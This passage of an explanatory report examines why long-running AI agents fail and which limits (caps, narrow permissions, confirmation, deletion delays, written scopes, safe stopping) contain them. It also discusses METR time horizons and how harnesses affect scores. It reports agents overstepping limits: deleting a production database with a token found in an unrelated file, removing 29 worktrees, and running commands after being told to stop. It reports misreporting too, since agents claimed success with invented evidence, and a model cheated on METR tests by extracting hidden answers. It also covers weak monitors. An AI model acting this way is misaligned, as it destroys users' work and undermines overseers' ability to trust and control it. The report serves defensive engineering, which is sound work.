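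In 58% of the failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted before checking. It lacked the necessary knowledge or skill in 33%, and something outside its control blocked it in 9%. The most common single cause, at 31%, was a false premise. In one run, an agent tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the reply "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed. It eventually created the folder in the administrator's home directory instead, so it probably had full rights all along.

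Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the last chance of recovery. In another 24%, the agent noticed that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong cause. These repairs made up 39% of all wasted steps, more than any other behavior. They closely resemble the replanning loop described above. Because people confirmed these labels, the resemblance makes the earlier finding more convincing.

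In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and invented evidence for it, usually starting once recovery had become impossible. A harness should therefore check reports of success independently, especially when they come late in a troubled run.

### Does the agent notice?

Zhao and colleagues also read the successful runs, which partly addresses the problem of studying only failures. Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared in similar shares of successful (74%) and failed (72%) runs, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

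Part of that gap arises because, in failed runs, they counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, which left the agent less time to respond. The difference is still large, and it suggests that using the evidence matters more than receiving it.

Noticing a mistake doesn't guarantee recovery. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 trajectories. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged that anything was wrong. Without an error message, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

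On software repairs, agents' reasoning missed the first mistake 76% of the time, but they still solved 72% of those tasks. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test shows the agent what is wrong and a passing test confirms the fix, whether or not the agent had suspected a problem. This is plausible, but the command-line tasks may also have been harder to rescue for other reasons.

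Agents are better at noticing explicit errors than wrong values that look plausible. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. So in the Leeds booking, a page that times out is less dangerous than one that gives last year's price.

A second model can also check a run for mistakes, but current models do this poorly. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a finished run. The best scores were 26.8% on software repairs and 32.3% on command-line tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor that read runs in progress. When it flagged a run as beyond recovery, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of such runs and almost never gave a warning in advance. It did better when it had the task's requirements, since an agent that ignores a requirement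 can look competent to a monitor that doesn't have that requirement.

These results make the 74% figure for a separate judge look optimistic. A judge that misses the first mistake could still be useful, because it might only need to detect one contradiction before the run ends.

Training may help more than size. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels, and it located mistakes better than the much larger models. Using Scout to choose the best of several complete attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, but on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, only from 75.6% to 78.0%. This method suits work in a sandbox, but not tasks where each attempt has effects that can't be undone, such as emailing forty guests.

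### Why the categories don't match

These studies sort failures differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Albayaydh and colleagues give its three main groups as specification problems, misalignment between agents, and verification failures.

MAST mostly describes symptoms, and one symptom can have many causes. Wang and colleagues applied its label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these, made-up information in another 16, and a bad handoff, a misread observation or a defective task description in the rest. A better verifier would need to check different things in each case. It should require a source to catch made-up information, and after a bad handoff it should check that the agents are working on the user's actual task.

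Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a separate study, made tasks longer in stages and collected more than 3,100 trajectories. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the models were versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length, which varied with the kind of task. The study sorts failures into seven categories that can overlap:

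- Four arise as the run unfolds: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, planning errors and accumulated mistakes. They account for 72.5% of the failures.
- Three reflect limits of the agent's design: lost memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. They account for the other 27.5%.

"Forgotten" here means the constraint is still in the context window but the agent no longer follows it. "Lost memory" means the text is no longer in the window. A larger context window might solve lost memory but not forgetting.

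A language model assigned these labels. They closely matched a human annotator's, but the comparison covered only 40 trajectories. The study concludes that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer, though its main breakdown is by task type, not length.

False assumptions seem to matter less in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* than in *Failure as a Process*, where false premises alone caused 31% of failures, but the two papers define their categories differently. If a command fails and the agent doesn't notice, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* can count this as an environment problem or as accumulated error. *Failure as a Process* uses "environment" only for obstacles outside the agent's control, and would probably classify this failure as the agent misusing information. The same event could therefore be evidence that agents need better environments or that they need better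 reasoning.

The studies agree more than their categories suggest. Both studies that timed the original fault place it early, and several find that a wrong belief or plan causes later errors that are easier to see. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid and repeated actions were the most common kind of mistake, but that about two thirds of these followed from an earlier mistake. Some of this agreement comes from shared material, since two of the studies use Terminal-Bench, and Wang and colleagues took some of their runs from the MAST collection.

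Studies disagree about whether a failure has one decisive cause. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of their failed runs; the failure built up gradually. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of 95 runs. In many of these cases, fixing the first mistake would not have been enough to prevent failure.

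Results from Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, also fit poorly with the idea that one early mistake causes a run to fail. Its runs can exceed 20 million tokens, and they went wrong when agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Answering a research question may depend heavily on the opening plan, but an agent running a business places new orders every week and can make a new mistake with any of them.

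### Teams may check less than one agent

Adding agents can reduce checking, even though it seems a natural way to increase it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, reported that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why.

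In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching that many cases in the test group would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program.

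With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models. Team members were less likely to test the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they noticed it. Differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

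The programmers' behavior is understandable, since each had a narrow assignment and following instructions closely is usually good. In the Leeds example, one subagent might book the boathouse while another writes the invitations. Both could do their jobs well without either checking that the address in the email matches the one on the booking.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any part of it.

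The explanation is weaker on the second programming task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse than the single agent, but testing, discovery and repair accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. A developer using any model would have to test the team itself, because the single agent's results didn't predict the team's.

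## What makes an agent run away, and what stops it?

An agent can run away in four ways. It can repeat a failed action, start subagents that start more subagents, take on more than the user asked for, or act quickly and destructively on a wrong belief. These need different limits. For example, a cap on the number of steps would stop an agent that keeps searching endlessly, but not one that deletes a database with a single command.

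### Repeating a failed action

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that did damage by retrying a failed task. The case originally comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A global financial-services company had deployed the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. When the agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to correct the record. Nobody had attacked the agent, but in under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

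The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the story. Churchill's account is also second-hand, based on *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on a security news site.

The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. An agent that waits for a large model's reply before every action rarely makes calls that fast, so this one probably sent many at once or used a tool that did.

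Even a slow loop gets expensive, because the harness resends a growing record at every step. If the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each step adds another 2,000, ten times as many steps use about 98 times as many tokens. Many providers charge less for cached text, which they have recently processed and stored. This table uses invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached text.

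| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | $5.10 | $0.69 |
| 500 | 250.5 million | $501 | $52 |

Caching makes the run cheaper, but the cost still grows much faster than the number of steps. Shortening the record slows this growth more. If the harness replaced the record with a brief summary every 100 steps, 500 steps would use a little over 50 million tokens. However, a summary that left out the failed attempts could lead the agent to repeat them.

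### Subagents that start subagents

Suppose the Leeds agent starts five subagents, one for each part of the city, and each of those starts five more to look at different kinds of venue. If this continues for four levels, the number of subagents is

$$5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780.$$

A limit of 50 steps per agent wouldn't prevent this. Including the original, the 781 agents could take 39,050 steps and use about 2 billion input tokens without any of them exceeding its limit.

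Real agents don't all start the same number of subagents. If each one starts $m$ on average, and $m$ is less than 1, the expected total, including the original agent, is

$$\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

That gives two agents when $m = 0.5$ and ten when $m = 0.9$. When $m$ reaches 1, the expected total is infinite. BabyAGI's task queue had the same problem. A small change to a prompt could push $m$ from 0.9 to 1.1, and a developer who tested only a few short runs might not see any difference.

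Agents can also multiply cloud resources, such as rented computers. InfoQ (2026) describes an agent that ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours in May 2026. It had a single credential with unrestricted rights to create these resources, and no spending limit. Like a subagent, a rented computer keeps costing money while the main agent does something else.

### Doing more than the user asked

Gaubert (2026), in *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove one old worktree (a separate working folder for a project). Gaubert had about 30 worktrees, several containing unsaved work. The agent suggested a wider clean-up, and Gaubert agreed without looking closely. Thirty seconds later, the agent had deleted all 29 active worktrees.

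The extra work usually looks helpful. Someone who wants one old folder removed might well want the others removed too, and a good human assistant would point them out. The agent goes wrong when it assumes that permission for the original task also covers the wider one.

An agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, deleted the company's production database without asking first, according to a post on X by its founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On April 24, 2026, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It looked for an access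 token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

### Acting quickly on a wrong belief

The PocketOS agent probably also misunderstood what it was deleting. When Crane asked it to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That fits the events, but an agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence.

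Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, after restoring a three-month-old backup and spending the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway has since recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirms. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, but Abdelwahab says in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed and that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume, while Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable.

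A second case involves many more files but much weaker evidence. In September 2026, a developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim and noted that the post had since been deleted. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) suggests that the post probably disappeared because it contained a photograph of a screen. That wouldn't make the story false, but all the coverage relies on one person's account.

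According to InternetUA, the developer wanted the agent to copy some files, then correct and test the copies without changing the originals. The test environment contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the live files. While clearing out the old test environment, the agent followed the links and deleted the files they led to. Of the roughly 55,550 files it deleted, only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the mistake to a cleanup script the agent wrote, which didn't recognize the links.

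The agent stayed within its task of rebuilding the test environment. But it was wrong about the folders, so the script made hundreds of mistaken deletions a second. Some of the damage was to the project's Git data, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

The developer had already given the agent ten similar tasks, and all ten had gone well. But an agent that fails on a quarter of such tasks would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time, so ten successes can't rule out even quite a high failure rate. They also show almost nothing about how bad a failure would be.

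The Tom's Hardware report *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another case of the same pattern, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

### How common are these failures?

Nobody knows how often agents run away. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, has the largest count cited here. It analyzes more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and identifies 344 verified, business-relevant cases of damage by agents, 188 of which involved no attacker.

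Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs that went well. The 188 failures would be about 1 in 5,000 if agents had done a million comparable tasks in that time, and about 1 in 5 million if they had done a billion. Public reports are a poor sample because companies have reasons to keep failures quiet, and a deleted database attracts more attention than a wasted $40. Cyera also sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

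The count is more useful for showing what kinds of damage occur. Cyera sees the clearest pattern in coding agents deleting things nobody told them to delete. It also lists 30 cases in which an agent's action took a service or physical system offline, and 23 in which the damage was hidden at first, such as invented records or false test results. Hidden damage is probably undercounted, since people can report only what they discover.

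### Which limit would have helped?

The table applies some common limits to the three main cases. Its entries are judgments based on the published accounts, because nobody has repeated the runs with the limits in place.

| Limit | Accounting agent | PocketOS | The 48,218 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on calls or spending | Yes, it would have cut the bill | No, one request did the damage | Probably not, if one script did the damage |
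| Detection of repetition | Probably | No | No |
| Narrow permissions | Partly: they would have protected live records but not cut the bill | Yes | Yes, if the agent could only read the live files |
| Confirmation by a person | Partly: nobody could review 15,000 calls | Yes, if the request showed what the volume held | Only if the request showed where the links led |
| Delay before permanent deletion | No | Yes | Yes |

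Caps and repetition checks suit the first two mechanisms, which do damage through many actions. They do little against a single destructive command. Permissions, confirmation and delays can stop that command, but an agent could still spend a lot of money on harmless searches.

### Caps that halt the run

The simplest cap is a step limit, like the turn limit in OpenAI's guide for developers. AutoGPT's continuous mode had no such limit unless the user set one. Default limits differ between frameworks and change between versions, so builders are safer setting the limit explicitly than relying on a default that wasn't chosen for their task.

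It is sensible to base the step cap on past runs. If 99% of successful runs finish within 60 steps, a cap of 60 interrupts one good run in a hundred. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent resends the full history each time, the cap also limits a run to at most 3.66 million input tokens. The harness can save a checkpoint and ask the user whether to continue, so that an interrupted run's work isn't lost.

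Subagents need a cap on their total number as well as their depth. Two levels of subagents total 30 if each parent creates five, but 2,550 if each creates fifty. They should also share one budget. If an agent and its 780 subagents each had a $20 limit, together they could spend $15,620. If they all drew on the same $20, their total spending would stay within the limit the user set.

A spending limit works only if it acts before the money has gone. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive, Jenkins, whose agent ran up about $1,000 over one weekend, and described how easily such costs go unnoticed until the bill arrives. A company's billing data may be about a day old, so InfoQ recommends sending alerts when an agent creates a resource, without waiting for the charge to appear. The possible overspend is simply

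$$\text{rate of spending} \times \text{delay before the stop}.$$

The accounting agent was spending roughly $50,000 an hour, so a check that took effect a minute late would have let through about $830. An alert a day later would have been useless because the run ended within the hour.

Churchill therefore recommends checking the limit before each paid action and halting the agent if the action would exceed it. A limit on the rate of calls could have stopped the accounting agent at its 200th call, when it would have spent about $670, based on the average price per call.

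When several agents share a budget, there is a further complication. Suppose $5 remains, and ten agents each check the budget before making a $4 call. All ten find enough money and together they spend $40. The harness can prevent this by reserving the money first:

```
before each paid action:
    cost = the most this action could cost
    if spent + reserved + cost > budget:
        halt the run and alert a person
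    reserved = reserved + cost

after the action:
    reserved = reserved - cost
    spent    = spent + actual cost
```

The check and the reservation have to happen as one operation, so that no other agent can check the budget in between.

A cap limits only what it counts. If one tool call sets off a thousand paid requests, a step limit counts it as one step, so the tool needs its own limit. Caps also don't measure the value of what an agent does, so an agent that has spent only a few cents can still email the wrong venue address to every guest.

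### Detecting repetition

A rule that stops the run after, say, three identical calls with identical results adds almost no overhead. It would miss an agent that changes a word in each call, and it would wrongly stop one that was checking every minute whether a booking had gone through. Tools meant for waiting should have their own, higher limit.

A better test is whether the agent is making progress. For a ledger, the harness could count the records that still need correcting and stop the run if the number hasn't fallen for a set number of steps. But a healthy agent also has unproductive stretches. Suppose an agent makes measurable progress on 30% of its steps, independently, and takes 200 steps. The chance that any given ten steps in a row bring no progress is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A 200-step run contains so many ten-step stretches that a ten-step limit would stop about 80% of healthy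 runs. A twenty-step limit would stop only about 4%.

The longer limit is clearly better here, but it lets a stuck agent take twenty useless steps. Twenty is fine for searches but too many for payments. The limit could therefore depend on the action, allowing twenty unproductive searches but only one unexplained payment failure.

Many tasks have no such number to count. Someone planning a party may read the pages of ten venues and reject them all, which rules out ten options but looks like no progress. A second model could judge whether the agent is stuck, but the studies of failed runs found that models often miss mistakes in other agents' work.

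When an agent can't solve a problem, the harness should pass the problem to somebody who can. The accounting agent could have left the corrupted record for a person and moved on to the rest of the ledger.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of its assumptions. If Crane's token had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion despite the agent's wrong guess about the staging environment.

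Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access at Railway. Tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace (a team's shared area) or one project, and outside apps can receive only the permissions a user grants them. Crane's token covered the whole account. People often choose broad access because it is the quickest way to get something working, and they may forget about the token until an agent finds it months later. Using tokens that expire soon and not leaving them in files helps. Railway's newer connection for agents does both and lets users choose which projects it can reach.

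A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use an approved tool on the wrong project if its permissions also cover that project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

The accounting agent could read and change its company's billing databases. Churchill argues that it should only have been able to propose corrections, which a person or another check would apply. The loop would still have wasted money, but it couldn't have changed live records. In the file-deletion case, the developer could have given the agent's account read-only access to the live files. Windows checks permissions at a file's real location, so the agent couldn't have deleted the files by following a link.

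For agents that create cloud resources, InfoQ recommends a separate cloud account for each workflow, with rules that block the most expensive kinds of machine. If an agent tries to rent one, it gets an error message and the account isn't charged.

Narrow permissions take time to set up, and they interrupt legitimate work. An agent that can't fix a mismatched credential has to wait for a person. If that happens ten times a day, somebody will be tempted to give it a broader token. It may be better to grant extra access that covers one task and expires automatically.

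Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing access its job requires. For example, an agent that pays venue deposits needs permission to make payments, which also lets it pay the wrong venue.

### Asking before an irreversible action

Cyera attributes the great majority of the deletions in its collection to coding agents that worked without a confirmation step. Confirmation lets a person notice a wrong belief before the agent acts on it, but only if the request includes the fact that the agent got wrong. At PocketOS, the request "Delete this volume?" might not have helped, because a user who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. A request that said the volume held the production database would probably have helped.

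Gaubert did approve the clean-up, but a request such as "Delete 29 worktrees, including several with unsaved work?" would have been harder to approve without checking. Ordinary code, not the model, should gather these details.

Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks too often. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take 33 minutes, mostly for harmless searches, and the user is unlikely to read the last fifty carefully. Confirmation can fail because the agent doesn't ask or because the user approves a mistake. If an agent asks before 92% of risky actions, as Operator did in OpenAI's tests, and the user catches 80% of the mistakes in those requests, confirmation stops about 74% of mistakes. If the user is tired of being interrupted and catches only 30%, it stops about 28%.

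It therefore makes sense to ask a person to confirm only actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The service that carries out the action is often the best place to ask. Crane argues that confirmation should require a step an agent can't complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email. A service can apply this rule to every deletion, whichever program requests it. But trusted programs also delete things automatically, and a company would have to approve those deletions by hand or make exceptions for them.

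A service can also make actions reversible, so that fewer questions are needed. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway (2026) extended the delay to those requests on May 1, a week after the PocketOS deletion. A delay interrupts nobody and works even when the user, the agent and the permissions have all failed. It requires extra storage, and somebody still has to notice the mistake within two days. It suits files and databases better than emails, although a harness could hold emails for a few minutes before sending them.

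### A written scope

A written scope sets out at the start what the agent may do, when it must ask and when it is finished. For the Leeds party, it might look like this:

```
goal:       one venue in Leeds, 40 people, 14 March
allowed:    search, read pages, submit one booking form
ask first:  any payment, any email to guests
never:      cancel or change an existing booking
finish:     when one booking is confirmed
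stop:       after 60 steps, or after spending $5 on the model
```

The scope helps most with tasks that grow. If the agent finds a better venue for next year's party, or an old reservation that looks like a duplicate, it can mention this in its report but can't act on it without a new instruction. The "finish" line also deals with an agent that completes the job and then looks for improvements.

Instructions in a prompt are easy to lose or misapply. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" on her email. This approach had worked on a small test inbox. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. AutoGPT's harness avoided one version of this problem by putting the user's goals into every prompt, however long the run.

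PocketOS also had written rules. The agent later quoted one that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command, so the wording didn't strictly cover it, although the intention was obvious. A rule that permits changes only in the staging environment would cover far more than a longer list of prohibited commands, which would always leave something out.

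Even that rule needs to be enforced by code that checks which environment a volume belongs to before allowing any change. If the model does the check and is wrong about the volume, the rule fails. In the Leeds scope, a program can easily enforce the limits on steps, payments and emails, but it would struggle with "cancel or change an existing booking" on a website where one button does several things.

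Writing the scope takes effort, and a scope that is too tight defeats the purpose of using an agent. If the boathouse requires an account before it accepts bookings, and nobody thought to let the agent create one, the agent has to stop and ask. Users will accept that interruption more readily for a £200 deposit than for a web search.

### Stopping safely

Every limit needs a defined action for when the agent reaches it. Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw with a message and had to switch off her computer. Crane describes a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING"; the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Both users were relying on the model to stop itself. A stop button should act on the harness, which can block the next tool call whatever the model writes.

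Stopping at an arbitrary moment can also cause damage, like the lock that an interrupted Git operation left behind in the recovery experiments. A harness could instead stop a run in this order:

1. Refuse new actions from the agent and all its subagents.
2. Let the current action finish if it is safe to do so. Otherwise, record its outcome as unknown.
3. Withdraw the agent's access to outside services.
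4. Pause anything the agent started that still costs money, such as rented computers.
5. Save the record, and tell a person what is finished, what isn't and what is uncertain.

The fourth item is to pause rented computers rather than delete them, because deleting one could destroy the only copy of some work. The harness needs its own access to pause them, since the agent has already lost its access.

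Where an agent can safely stop depends on the job. If the Leeds agent stops after paying the deposit, the venue is booked but the invitations haven't been sent, which is acceptable as long as the agent reports it. An agent that is moving a database between two servers might leave both unusable if it stopped halfway, so the builder needs to plan safe stopping points and treat the work between them as a single unit.

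After a harmful mistake, an agent shouldn't start repairs on its own. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realizes they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. In the file-deletion case, InternetUA reports that the agent instead told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. Stopping promptly is useful after a deletion because new files can overwrite deleted data still on the disk.

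## How much depends on the framework and how much on the model?

Better models probably explain most of agents' improvement since 2023, but changing the harness can still move the same model's score by 30 percentage points. A harness's effect also depends on the model it runs, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the improvement.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR update, November 20, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra has reached this level and that the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

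"Finish" needs some care here, because METR's main measure is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is

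$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$T_{80}=T_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.86$, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of 40-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about eight hours.

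The horizon is measured in the time people take to do a task, not the time an agent takes, which is typically several times shorter on tasks it completes. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

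METR also warns that its human times don't show how long experienced employees would take. The people it tests have little context, like new hires, so a colleague who knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work.

Estimates of long time horizons are especially uncertain. METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier set of tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

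The way cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon even more than the number of tasks does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Metavert lists three horizons for the model: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of them robust. It also believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the harness's prompts as well as on the model itself.

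The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the results.

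Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Models are more clearly weak at work that depends on judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

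### Success on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates how often agents complete the tasks the company's own researchers give them. In October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

An earlier report from September 6, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), explains the basic method. An AI agent classified the researchers' sessions by whether the task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If, for example, 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

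Differences in the tasks and the scoring may help explain why OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours is only 46% when METR's time horizon is a working week. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a research task may depend on a conversation from last month or on code that only two people understand. OpenAI's figure also counts only tasks completed without help. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

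The kind of work makes a large difference to success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the average without any improvement in the agents. For example, if agents succeed on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, an increase in routine tasks from 5% to 43% of the total would raise the average from 23% to 46%.

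That would be an extreme shift, and OpenAI saw researchers delegating higher-level work during the year, which probably made success harder. So agents very likely improved. But OpenAI changed both its models and its harnesses in these months, and we can't tell from the figures which change helped more.

### The same model in different harnesses

To separate the two causes, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. The creators of WeaveBench did this with 114 tasks that combine a graphical screen with a command line. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, reproduce the results, which include two leading models in four harnesses:

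| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI, from OpenAI | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own company's harness and worst in the rival's. Their averages over the four harnesses are almost equal, at 29.4% and 28.7%. Testing both models only in Claude Code would suggest that Opus is far better, while testing them only in Codex CLI would suggest the opposite.

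A likely reason is that companies train a model and develop its harness together. A model trained with one file-editing tool may make mistakes with another that requires a different format. If so, a harness is partly an interface that the model has learned to use, and replacing it can worsen the model's performance even if the new harness has more features.

WeaveBench also reports results for a series of OpenAI models in OpenClaw. GPT-5.1-codex passed 1.8% of tasks, GPT-5.2-codex 6.1%, GPT-5.3-codex 18.4%, GPT-5.4 22.8% and GPT-5.5 33.3%. These gains did not require rewriting the harness for each model, which is good evidence that much of the recent progress comes from models.

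Both the framework and the model have had large effects on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. In results verified by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, and quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The model was the same, so the setup accounts for the difference of almost 30 points. But leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Most of the rise to 70.3% must therefore have come from newer models, unless the standard setup also changed substantially.

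The adapted setup also changes the ranking. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. That is higher than Astra's score with the standard setup but lower than Astra's score with the adapted one. To compare the models at their best, a tester would have to adapt a setup to Fable too.

### A harness that keeps its own record

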